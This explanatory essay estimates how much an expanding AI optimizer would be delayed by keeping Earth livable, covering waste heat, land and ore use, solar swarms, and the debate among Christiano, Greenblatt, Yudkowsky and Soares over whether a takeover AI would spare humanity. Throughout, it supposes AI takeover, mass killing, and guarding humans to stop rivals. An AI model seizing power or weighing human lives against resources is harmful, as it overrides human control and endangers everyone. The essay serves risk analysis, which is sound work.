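# Keeping Earth Habitable During Rapid AI Expansion: The Engineering Options and the Delay Each Would Cost

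## What has to be kept livable, and why fast growth threatens it

Earth stays livable because it loses heat to space about as fast as it absorbs heat from the Sun, at a temperature that suits plants, animals and people. Human industry already disturbs that balance a little. An artificial intelligence (AI) that controlled the economy and could build robots, factories and power plants without waiting for human workers might disturb it a great deal. The damage could be purely a side effect of growth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes how industrial growth alone could kill everyone by boiling the oceans, consuming the living world for energy and material, or dismantling the planet.

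Suppose that an AI held such power and expanded at full speed. What would it have to do differently for Earth to stay livable, and how much later would it reach the same size? An *expanding optimizer* is an AI, or a group of AIs, that keeps acquiring energy and matter because having more of them serves its goals, whatever those goals are. The *delay cost* of a constraint is how much later the optimizer reaches a given size because it accepted that constraint, measured in days, months or years. Whether an optimizer would accept a constraint depends partly on its goals and partly on the delay cost, and engineering analysis can address only the delay cost.

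### Growth by doubling

When machines build more machines, their capacity grows exponentially. It doubles in a fixed period, called the *doubling time*, as long as there is enough energy, material and room. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, it would be about a thousand times its original size after ten years. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined, so an economy halfway to some limit is one doubling away from reaching it.

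A shorter doubling time doesn't change the number of these doublings, but they happen sooner. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the growth of energy use in the industrial era at about 2% a year, which means a doubling roughly every 35 years. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes a much faster scenario in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology (machinery on a very small scale that can build almost any structure physics permits), with physical labour potentially doubling in days or weeks. Binder reached a similar pace for energy without nanotechnology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, he designed a minimal solar power system whose parts need to last one year instead of the usual twenty-five, and found that the industry building it could double in between ten days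 and a month. At two weeks per doubling, thousandfold growth takes less than five months.

If one of two identical optimizers takes three weeks instead of two for each of its first ten doublings and then returns to two, it will reach every later size ten weeks after the other. A constraint that slows growth only early on therefore causes a fixed delay, while one that slows growth permanently adds more delay with every doubling.

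### Earth's energy balance

The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives standard values of 1,361 watts for the sunlight crossing each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance, and 6,378 kilometres for Earth's radius at the equator. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a disc of that radius facing the Sun. Multiplying the disc's area by the strength of the sunlight gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

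Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so incoming sunlight averages about 340 watts per square metre over day and night, equator and poles. According to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of this back to space. Air, land and sea absorb the rest, about 240 watts per square metre, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. In a steady climate, Earth emits the same amount as infrared radiation.

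Temperature keeps the two flows in balance. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet that receives extra heat warms until it radiates the extra away, then stays at the new temperature. Because radiation rises so steeply with temperature, Earth is fairly stable, but enough added heat would still make it dangerously hot. If machines released as much heat on Earth as the planet now absorbs from the Sun, the average surface temperature would rise from about 15 °C to around 70 °C, according to the simple balance model that Balbi and Lingam use. That model leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would probably add to the warming. The *heat ceiling*, the most added heat Earth can take while staying livable for people and ecosystems, is far below the amount in this example.

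Earth's incoming and outgoing energy are slightly out of balance. They nearly matched at the start of the industrial era, but greenhouse gases, aerosols and changes in land use have since widened the gap, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ocean Heat Reveals Earth's Energy Imbalance* (2026). *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) reports that the gap has more than doubled since 1976–1995 and puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C. The disturbance behind that warming is only about 1% of what Earth absorbs, based on the greenhouse effect of 2.7 watts per square metre from human activity that Balbi and Lingam cite.

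Machines also warm the Earth directly, though so far much less than greenhouse gases do. Nearly all the energy that machines and computers use ends up as *waste heat*, which is new heat, whereas greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat already present. Improving efficiency cannot eliminate waste heat, because the second law of thermodynamics requires some loss at every energy conversion. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That averages about 2 × 10¹³ watts over the year, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface.

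The table sets these powers side by side. Its last two columns are plain arithmetic on the rounded figures.

| Power | Watts | Multiple of human use | Doublings from human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Binder's solar system on all of Earth's land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 300 | 8 |
| Sunlight that Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 | 13 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 | 13 |
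| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 44 |

If today's economy doubled its power use 13 times, it would use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. Another 31 doublings would bring it to the Sun's total output. An optimizer that aimed to use most of the Sun's power would therefore do most of its growing away from Earth anyway, and Earth matters to its schedule mainly as its starting point.

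### Three threats and the constraints that answer them

Heat is the most direct threat, and how soon it becomes dangerous depends heavily on the energy source. Energy from a nuclear reactor, or beamed down from orbit, is all additional heat for Earth's surface. A solar panel on the ground mostly diverts sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and it adds heat only because it is darker than whatever it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an ideal panel, which reflects nothing and wastes nothing, adds about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power. Real panels add more. Containing this threat requires a limit on the heat that industry releases on Earth, set at or below the heat ceiling. Growth beyond that limit has to happen in space, where machines lose heat mainly through *radiators*, surfaces that emit it as infrared light.

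Ground-based solar power leads to the second threat, the use of land and matter. The best-known depiction is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent system kills humanity because people obstruct its plan of "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". In Binder's solar analysis, a system covering all land on Earth would deliver about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Building it would take some 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, against known resources of 1.5 billion, and 164 billion tonnes of iron, nearly twice present reserves. An industry that occupied 1% of the land would need fewer than seven doublings to occupy all of it, which would take about three months if it doubled every two weeks.

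To leave most of the land, sea and crust alone, an optimizer would have to move its growth off-world early. It would need a *seed factory*, the smallest set of machines that can be delivered to the Moon or another body and grow there from local material. The first factory's startup time could affect the delay more than its weight does, because an unconstrained rival would keep doubling during that time.

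Loss of sunlight comes later. An optimizer that has outgrown Earth would probably build a *collector swarm*, or Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A swarm dense enough to catch nearly all of the Sun's light would also catch Earth's share, and the planet would freeze, or overheat if the collectors gave off enough heat. Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 4.5 parts in ten billion. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the same fraction and argues that its small size is no reason to expect a superintelligence to leave that light for Earth. A billionaire does not hand a stranger 77 dollars merely because the sum is trivial to him. The engineering solution to shading is a *sunlight corridor*, a region between the Sun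 and Earth that is kept clear of collectors.

These constraints limit expansion at different times. Heat and land become pressing within the first dozen or so doublings, when the optimizer is still small and has nowhere else to work. The corridor constrains only a mature swarm, which by then can build everywhere else around the Sun. Keeping Earth livable may therefore delay expansion mostly in its early months, even though the largest structures come at the end.

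### What counts as sparing Earth

Saving people and saving Earth are different projects that require different sacrifices. Greenblatt separates three possible goals, and the least demanding is to keep people only as digital copies. An AI would scan each brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer, which nobody can do yet, and could then use the planet for anything. Greenblatt counts this as survival only for people who consent, or who would consent on reflection.

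Keeping people physically alive in shelters is more demanding. A shelter needs air, water, food, power and cooling, but the people inside could survive even if the surface were dark, lifeless and hot enough to boil the oceans.

The most demanding goal is a living Earth, where forests, oceans and people continue under an open sky. Greenblatt describes this goal as avoiding catastrophic environmental damage from industrial expansion. The heat ceiling, the limits on land use and mining, and the sunlight corridor would then all apply at once across the entire planet. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a living Earth might use a thousand times as large a share of the optimizer's eventual resources as digital copies would, though he thinks both shares are tiny.

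From here on, the subject is a living Earth. A low published estimate for shelters or digital copies is little help in judging what it would take to spare the oceans.

### A thin literature

Few people have tried to work any of this out. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, observes that writers on AI have thought hard about how capable the systems might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. One of its examples is a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch proposes defining one technology concretely, stating what the AIs can do (how many there are, how fast they run, what machines they control), and then estimating the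 time or resources needed.

The organisation could think of only one public analysis that does this with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's study of solar power. The closest older work it mentions is by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who combined a design for self-copying probes with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the *reachable universe*, all the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach despite cosmic expansion.

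Engineering calculations can be right long before anyone builds the machine. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples, and that the method is better at showing that a technology is possible than at predicting when someone will build it. Binder's study examines how quickly an energy industry on Earth could double, so the delay from leaving that fast path has to be calculated separately. Binder also acknowledges that robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, might multiply more slowly than solar panels.

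Slow transport of materials would lengthen the doubling time of growth, but it would not change the limits on what keeps Earth habitable. Kaveh (2026), writing as a physicist in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on the physical part. He is right about the missing physics. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and concludes that extinction by AI in the foreseeable future is highly unrealistic. But slower growth can still reach the limits. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing at only about 1% a year would end Earth's habitability in a thousand years or less.

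The published delay figures are weaker evidence than either Binder's calculation or the climate model. Most are short guesses in forum discussions. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive, the middle of his three goals, would cause a slowdown of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He gives no derivation and calls his own notes "pretty low-effort".

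## The view that sparing Earth costs weeks to a year

Some people who take the danger of AI takeover seriously, including Greenblatt, still think that sparing Earth would delay an expanding optimizer very little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, had put the view more briefly two years earlier, in a comment on Nate Soares's forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares had argued that an AI indifferent to living things would destroy them, either by burning plants and animals for fuel or by surrounding the Sun with collectors, which would leave them to freeze.

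Christiano asked for numbers and gave his own guess, which was that an AI could gain something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans, mainly because it could move faster. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so one that kept Earth livable enough for people to survive would have to go somewhat slower. He thought the slowdown was complicated to estimate, but guessed it would be "more like a month than a year". Many people at MIRI, where Soares works, expect AI to go very abruptly from modest ability to overwhelming power. Christiano found views of that kind implausible, but thought the slowdown would be hours or days if they were right.

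Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, wrote in the same thread that he agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full". This is limited support for the one-month estimate, because most of the comment concerns whether an AI would care about people at all, and Shulman offered no delay figure of his own. Soares replied that he had not thought much about the subject, and he did not dispute the estimate.

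### What each estimate covers

The question came up before Christiano's comment, in a forum thread from about 2018, where one writer estimated how useful the atoms in human bodies would be to an AI. All living people together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms and the planets about 2.6 × 10²⁷, so people make up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the material. A space station to house everyone might need a thousand times their weight. If an AI took thirty years to turn all the planets into spacecraft, setting aside material for the station would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds.

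Another participant answered that the atoms were obviously irrelevant and asked how much time an AI would lose by scanning people before destroying their bodies, by moving them off Earth, by leaving part of Earth habitable, or by leaving most of it habitable. The participant expected that someone could estimate each delay to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The first writer replied "without calculations" that an AI which left Earth alone and built only from other planets and asteroids would lose about a year, give or take a factor of ten. Taken literally, that range runs from five weeks to ten years. The questioner also favoured about a year, but could imagine a shorter delay because an AI would only need to launch a small amount of heavy technology.

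Greenblatt gave more figures in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where a commenter pressed him on the difference between sheltering people and sparing the planet. The most recent guess comes from a comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that polled readers on which outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AGI) they would count as doom.

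| Estimate | Date | What the AI does | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread on human atoms, first writer | About 2018 | Leaves Earth entirely alone | About 1 year, within a factor of ten |
| Thread on human atoms, second participant | About 2018 | The same | About 1 year, perhaps less |
| Christiano, under *But why would the AI kill us?* | 2023 | Keeps Earth livable enough for human survival | Nearer a month than a year |
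| Christiano, on MIRI-style views | 2023 | The same, with much more abrupt growth | Hours or days |
| Greenblatt, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* | September 2025 | Keeps people physically alive | Probably under a month, very likely under a year |
| Greenblatt, in the discussion | 2025 | Moves people into shelters, if AI progress is fast | Probably under a month |
| Greenblatt, in the discussion | 2025 | Avoids destroying Earth and grows more in space | Under 3 years, probably under 1 |
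| Comment on *Quick polls on AGI doom* | Poll of 30 December 2025 | Spares Earth from overheating | About a month |

None of the figures in the table comes with a published calculation. The only calculated figure in these discussions is the 0.2 milliseconds, which covers just the material for a space station.

The estimates also agree less than they appear to, because they cover different outcomes. Greenblatt's one-month estimate is for people in shelters, and his estimate for the planet is much longer. The one-month estimate in the poll comment is for preventing overheating and doesn't specify how much land or ore the AI could take. The older thread considers leaving Earth entirely alone, which is stricter than keeping it livable, since a livable Earth could still have some mines and factories. Christiano's wording falls somewhere in between, because an Earth on which humans can survive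 could have lost most of its forests and reefs.

These guesses may also not be independent. The poll includes a diagram by Christiano, and a reply beneath it cites his view that most people would survive a takeover, so the second estimate of a month may have been influenced by the first.

### Why delay matters more than sunlight or land

People who hold this view treat delay as the main loss because the other losses stay fixed as the optimizer expands to more stars. Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and its land and rock are similarly limited. Greenblatt argues that an AI could later give humans an entire star using far less than a hundred-billion-billionth (10⁻²⁰) of all galactic resources. But a late start delays every later expedition, and some distant galaxies recede beyond reach in the meantime.

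This ranking depends on there being other stars to reach. An AI that stayed at the Sun and finished its collector swarm a month late would lose a month of the Sun's full output, which is as much energy as it would give up by leaving Earth its light for about 180 million years. A year's delay would match about 2.2 billion years of Earth's light. Since the Sun has several billion years left, an AI confined to the Solar System might lose as much energy by sparing Earth's light as by delaying, or more. For an AI that expects to settle billions of galaxies, Earth's light remains a tiny part of one star's output, while the loss from delay grows with everything it hopes to reach.

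Christiano also considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a much more important and much more plausible danger than a swarm that blocks the Sun. Limiting heat and pollution in the early months, while the optimizer still worked mainly on Earth, could slow all its growth.

The energy from burning Earth's living things adds little to the case for destroying them. Soares recalled that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy that the same area receives from the Sun in a day. If so, burning it would provide a one-time gain of about ten days' sunlight on that area. Christiano considers this negligible compared with the time lost by protecting the habitat.

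Soares also argued that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, and that killing them could be easier than watching them forever. Shulman answered that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, using little compute compared with the resources needed to feed and sustain that person. The guards would be needed permanently, but like the sunlight Earth needs, the resources they used would not grow with the AI's territory. If Shulman is right, guarding humans adds very little to what an AI would give up by sparing them.

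Delay could matter much more to an AI that has rivals. Christiano points out that expanding a couple of days sooner hardly increases the total resources a society of AIs can obtain, but it can give one of them a much larger share. In a war or an uncoordinated race, an AI might therefore refuse a delay that would be trivial if all of them accepted it. Greenblatt makes the same exception. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, whereas Soares expected one AI to gain a decisive lead too quickly for long fights over resources.

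Someone can expect sparing Earth to cause only a short delay and still see a substantial chance of mass death. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Greenblatt first estimated a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people, and later in the discussion raised his estimate of the chance that more than half would die to about 35%.

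### How the speed of growth changes the price

Christiano's two figures, a month and a few hours or days, differ because a faster-growing industry recovers from a setback sooner. Suppose that sparing Earth sets an optimizer back by two doublings. The delay is four weeks if its industry doubles every two weeks, two days if it doubles every day, and two years if it doubles every year, as in Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

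A one-month delay therefore fits best with an industry that doubles in weeks. That pace is within the range Binder found for short-lived solar equipment, but much faster than some other forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) infers from the current pace of building factories and robots that industrial output could eventually double every few years or even every few months. If output doubled every three years, a one-month delay would be less than 3% of one doubling time. Anyone who expected growth at that pace would have to explain why protecting the oceans, land and climate would delay industry so little.

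Commenters on Soares's post also disagreed about speed. One expected superintelligence to arrive less than six months after AI matched humans, and thought the most advanced physical technologies would take closer to one year than ten after that, possibly only a month. Another thought that limits on energy, materials, cooling and robotic handling would make growth within hours or days nearly impossible, however intelligent the AI was.

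Faster industry shortens some parts of the delay more than others. A spacecraft still needs time to reach another planet, and people can tolerate being moved only so fast. Getting eight billion people into shelters within one day would mean moving more than 90,000 every second. The estimate of a delay of hours or days is hard to believe for a plan that includes such a move, unless the AI completes most of the move before it has to stop growing.

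### The cheaper route through shelters

Under Greenblatt's plan for keeping everyone alive, the AI does most of the work while it grows. It first expands at full speed on Earth until its industry can build shelters for the whole population, then builds them and moves people in. If heat or pollution would kill people still outside, it pauses its expansion until they are safe. It then resumes growth and improves the shelters as its resources increase.

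Only the pause counts as delay. Building the shelters takes machines and materials away from other projects, but by then an optimizer would have plenty of both. Today's energy supply averages about 2.5 kilowatts per person. If a sealed shelter needed ten times as much, to grow food under lamps and keep its occupants cool, eight billion people would need 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 3% of what Binder's solar power system would deliver if it covered all of Earth's land.

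The length of the pause depends mostly on how quickly people can be moved into shelters. Moving eight billion people in thirty days means moving about 270 million a day, or 3,000 a second. Shelters close to where people live would make this easier, as would starting the move long before the surface became dangerous. An AI that did both might pause for only a few days. If it waited until conditions were deadly, or if many people resisted, the pause could last far longer than a month. Greenblatt's estimate thus depends on good planning as well as fast industry, and is conditional on fairly quick AI progress.

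Rescuing fewer people would cut the delay further. In one outcome in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an AI puts about a thousand people in a bunker while its expansion overheats Earth, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. Moving a thousand people would barely delay the expansion. An estimate of the delay needed for "human survival" can therefore be very low because it counts an outcome in which almost everyone dies, though Greenblatt's route is meant for the whole population.

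### Scanning people instead

Preserving people as digital copies seems to take even fewer resources, since the AI could store the copies without running them until it had resources to spare. Greenblatt thinks scanning would save less than it seems to, because the AI would still have to reach everyone and scan them before they died. As with shelters, the main burden would be a short delay, of comparable length. He estimates that once the AI had secured its power, keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times as many resources as preserving them digitally.

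The commenter debating Greenblatt found even a factor of a thousand surprisingly small, since supporting people and their descendants indefinitely is a much larger task than storing a file. But Greenblatt was comparing losses for an AI that would eventually own galaxies, and for such an AI the long-term upkeep of humanity is negligible compared with any initial delay. The commenter came to accept that the main questions were how much the AI would be slowed at the start and how much it valued what it lost.

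In another of the poll's outcomes, an AI freezes humanity while Earth overheats and revives everyone once the planet has recovered. This would avoid the need to perfect brain scanning first, but it would require a way to revive frozen people, which nobody has, and a planet that recovers. One respondent asked whether any serious literature examined this outcome or gave a reason to expect it. The same respondent thought most of the outcomes between extinction and human control were unstable, because people who were powerless, worthless to the AI and in its way would end up dead.

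Consent is a problem even if the technology works. The commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a physical life at some modest standard, and a digital life a thousand times better. Most might choose the digital life, but the commenter considered this ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt replied that an AI with some regard for people could quite naturally choose not to scan those who see scanning as death, since keeping them physically alive would require so little more.

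His answer lets people who refuse scanning keep their bodies, but it doesn't help people who refuse to leave home, because under the shelter plan staying on the surface eventually becomes deadly. The commenter also doubted that a slightly kind AI would want to preserve humans exactly as they are, when it could care about them in many other ways.

Both routes would also mean losing Earth's existing ecosystems, including its forests and reefs, although the AI could save genetic records of other species and rebuild some habitats later.

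Greenblatt gave his longer estimate, for sparing the planet itself, in reply to a commenter. The commenter suspected that it could matter a great deal whether an AI began its collector swarm at full speed with material from Earth or had to start on the Moon and then move to Mercury, where delays would be harder to avoid. Greenblatt thought the difference was small as a fraction of everything a patient AI could eventually own. He did not describe how industry would get started on the Moon or Mercury, or how long its first factories would take to catch up with those on Earth.

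## The view that Earth gets used because it is the fastest place to start

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI would use Earth because that is where it starts. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's companion site, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they answer the common objection that the Solar System has plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. They reply that the AI will already be on Earth when it begins to expand, and could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn Earth's matter into probes bound for other stars. Leaving Earth alone "costs time", they argue, and distant galaxies move out of reach during the delay.

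### The head start

Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how much time an AI would save by starting on Earth, but there are good reasons to expect a real difference. An AI that has just taken over has power stations, mines, chip factories and ports on Earth, and none of these on the Moon. Every machine it uses on the Moon has to arrive by rocket or come from a factory whose first parts arrived that way. Air and water can cool machines on Earth, whereas machines in space need radiators. Earth catches very little of the Sun's light, but it holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, which makes it a large part of the rock within easy reach.

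Doublings give a rough measure of this head start. If an AI abandoned its industry on Earth and carried on with an off-world factory a thousandth of the size, it would be ten doublings behind, or twenty weeks if its machines double every two weeks. With a factory a millionth of the size, it would be twenty doublings, or forty weeks, behind. Travel and slower growth in space would add to the delay.

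The starting sizes are only illustrations, but at that pace of growth the head start lasts only months. Greenblatt guesses that sparing the planet would delay expansion by probably less than a year, which is in the same range. Both sides could therefore agree on the length of the delay and still disagree about whether an AI would accept it.

The commenter who told Greenblatt that starting on the Moon and Mercury might be much slower was probably Raemon, a LessWrong writer who had defended the book in *The title is reasonable* (2025). The exchange, in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, continued a comparison of losses that Greenblatt had made under Raemon's post. The commenter said the AI would face "a major early choice" between using Earth to work its way up to intergalactic probes and taking only as much as left Earth mostly functional for people, with the rest coming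 from other planets. The commenter had not calculated the difference. Greenblatt answered that the delay would reduce the AI's eventual resources by something like a billionth. The commenter agreed that the fraction was small but said it still meant losing a lot of galaxies.

However, an AI can start on Earth without using it up. It could rely on existing factories, ores and water for its early doublings, send seed factories into space, and stop growing on Earth before the surface became unlivable. It would keep most of the head start but give up later growth on Earth, which could be a serious loss because the last doublings are the largest. The resulting delay would depend on how fast its industry could grow off-world.

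The book's fictional takeover story ends in Chapter 9 with an AI that doesn't stop. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. They describe the individual technologies as speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence would work close to physical limits. The technologies include boiling the oceans as coolant and star lifting, which means pulling hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in reactors that capture almost all the energy. On boiling the oceans, they refer readers to a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas, who coined the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of a planet's ecosystems by self-replicating technology.

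The oceans could absorb a great deal of heat, but boiling them may not be the fastest way for an AI to expand. Yudkowsky and Soares don't compare this approach with moving computers into space early.

### Why a low price may not help

Proponents also say that an AI truly indifferent to people has no reason to accept even a very short delay for them. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could harvest both the Sun and the living world, even though, as people point out, the living world contains very little energy by comparison. If living things contain more energy than it takes to collect it, burning them would let the AI think, design or launch probes a little sooner. The same test applies to seawater and ore.

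The companion site illustrates this with smaller examples. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, though it would take almost no effort, and most people don't give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it in surplus. A human body needs about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to provide that power only if it prefers the result to anything else it could do with it.

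The 800 gigawatts would cover only the energy that human bodies use. The sunlight reaching a living Earth is about 200,000 times as much. The difference is irrelevant to an AI that doesn't care about humans or a living Earth, since it has no reason to give up even the smaller amount.

Soares uses horses and cows to show what happens to creatures that stop being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and some people keep the remaining ones because they enjoy having them. Cows survive partly because people can't yet turn the matter in them into something they would rather have. A superintelligence might be able to turn people, and most other life on Earth, into something it would rather have.

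Even an indifferent AI would weigh the gain against the effort and risk of taking it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight argued that killing people for their atoms might not be worth it, because the AI would have to fight them, break whatever laws and norms still held, and risk looking dangerous to other AIs, all for material it could easily replace. Another answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology might kill everyone before anyone could respond, in which case the fighting would take very little effort.

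The argument that an AI could easily find replacement materials works better for human bodies than for the planet. Carbon and water are abundant on Earth, so an AI gains almost nothing by taking them from people. Replacements for Earth's crust or oceans are on other worlds, and getting there takes the time that the AI is trying to save.

### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote his 2024 essay against a claim he considered common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. His counterexample is Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, who had about $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77.18 just because they ask.

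Yudkowsky doubts that people could buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that the law doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to cover its own upkeep, which is why owners could send horses to glue factories once they had cars. To pay for Earth's sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with the same light, which he thinks would be surprising.

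The argument also assumes that at least one AI would want nearly all the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect such an AI is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His more technical reason is that an AI with many different goals probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help it achieve, and even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't lazy. Neither reason depends on the comparison with Arnault.

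Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One noted that he had given at least tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put his giving at about $100 million, which is more than a million times the sum in the analogy.

Yudkowsky answers this at the end of the essay. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and any particular item would probably not be among them. According to one participant, an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates as the example and dealt with philanthropy directly. Gates gives away a great deal, but for purposes he has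 chosen.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the Solar System gives an AI no reason to spare Earth, even though it makes sparing Earth a smaller sacrifice. His analogy doesn't show that no AI would care about people, and he doesn't use it to argue that. The $77 in the analogy represents only sunlight and leaves out the delay, which matters most to Christiano and Greenblatt.

A better objection is that people would be asking to keep something they already have. Commenters on both Yudkowsky's and Soares's posts thought an AI might respect existing beings even if it had no wish to create them. Such an AI would need only some reluctance to destroy whoever was living on a planet, not a preference for humans over every other use of it. It might be just as reluctant to destroy a planet of intelligent octopuses.

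One participant replied with a satire in which people beg a future AI to spare Earth. The AI points out that all its predecessors could ask for an Earth too, and that humans never set Africa aside for wild primates. Humans made parks out of scattered pieces of low-value land, mostly for their own pleasure and when they gave up little by doing so. Someone else found this more hopeful than it sounded, because Earth's share of the planets' mass (about 0.2%) is probably no larger than national parks' share of Earth's land. But the comparison is less hopeful in terms of economic value, because Earth is the most valuable site there is for an AI that is just starting to expand.

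### How much caring would be enough

If an AI cares even slightly about humans, how much it would lose by sparing Earth matters. This was Christiano's main criticism of Soares. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and observed that most human societies would spend far more on all sorts of goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

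Soares replied that his post assumed indifference and did not try to prove it. Elsewhere in the post, he said he expected indifference because making an AI care even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved version rather than keep the originals. People who decided to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Likewise, an AI with a slight fondness for forests could leave Earth with something its present inhabitants wouldn't recognise as a forest.

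People also disagree about what it means to care slightly. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined that preserving Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion, which is a tiny fraction but still about a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples. They buy only peaches, unless they particularly like variety. An AI could value Earth the way this person values apples, and never be willing to give up a galaxy for it.

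Greenblatt meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth of one's resources even after learning how much they could achieve. Human beings often behave this way. He argued that even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He estimated a roughly 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep humans alive. A sceptic in the same discussion thought survival through an AI's own kindness was at most about 25% likely, and personally put it much lower. These guesses are about people surviving, and sparing the whole planet would require the AI to give up more.

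Greenblatt also criticised the book's online material for not dealing seriously with how little an AI would give up by keeping people alive. In a comment under *The title is reasonable*, he guessed that not boiling the oceans or consuming the living world would delay an AI by something like a week to a year. Soares replied that he thought survival was less likely than Greenblatt did and that he counted more outcomes as death, such as an AI changing people into something as different from them as dogs are from wolves.

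Raemon agreed that it was fair to reject the book's title on the grounds that an AI might be slightly kind and would give up very little by sparing humanity. Raemon could imagine this happening but thought it unlikely, because colonial powers had destroyed whole populations and moved the survivors onto reservations, and an AI would probably be much less kind than the Europeans had been.

A fully indifferent AI would have no reason to accept any delay, whether a week or a year. For an AI that cares a little about people, the length of the delay could decide whether they survive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. While Earth is intact, that might be enough, because air and a tolerable climate cost the AI nothing to provide. In an economy that is rapidly taking Earth apart, a dollar would no longer be enough, because oxygen, food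 and a protected place to live would become expensive products, and leaving Earth alone would mean giving up everything the AI could have built from it.

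## The view that industry and computing will leave Earth anyway

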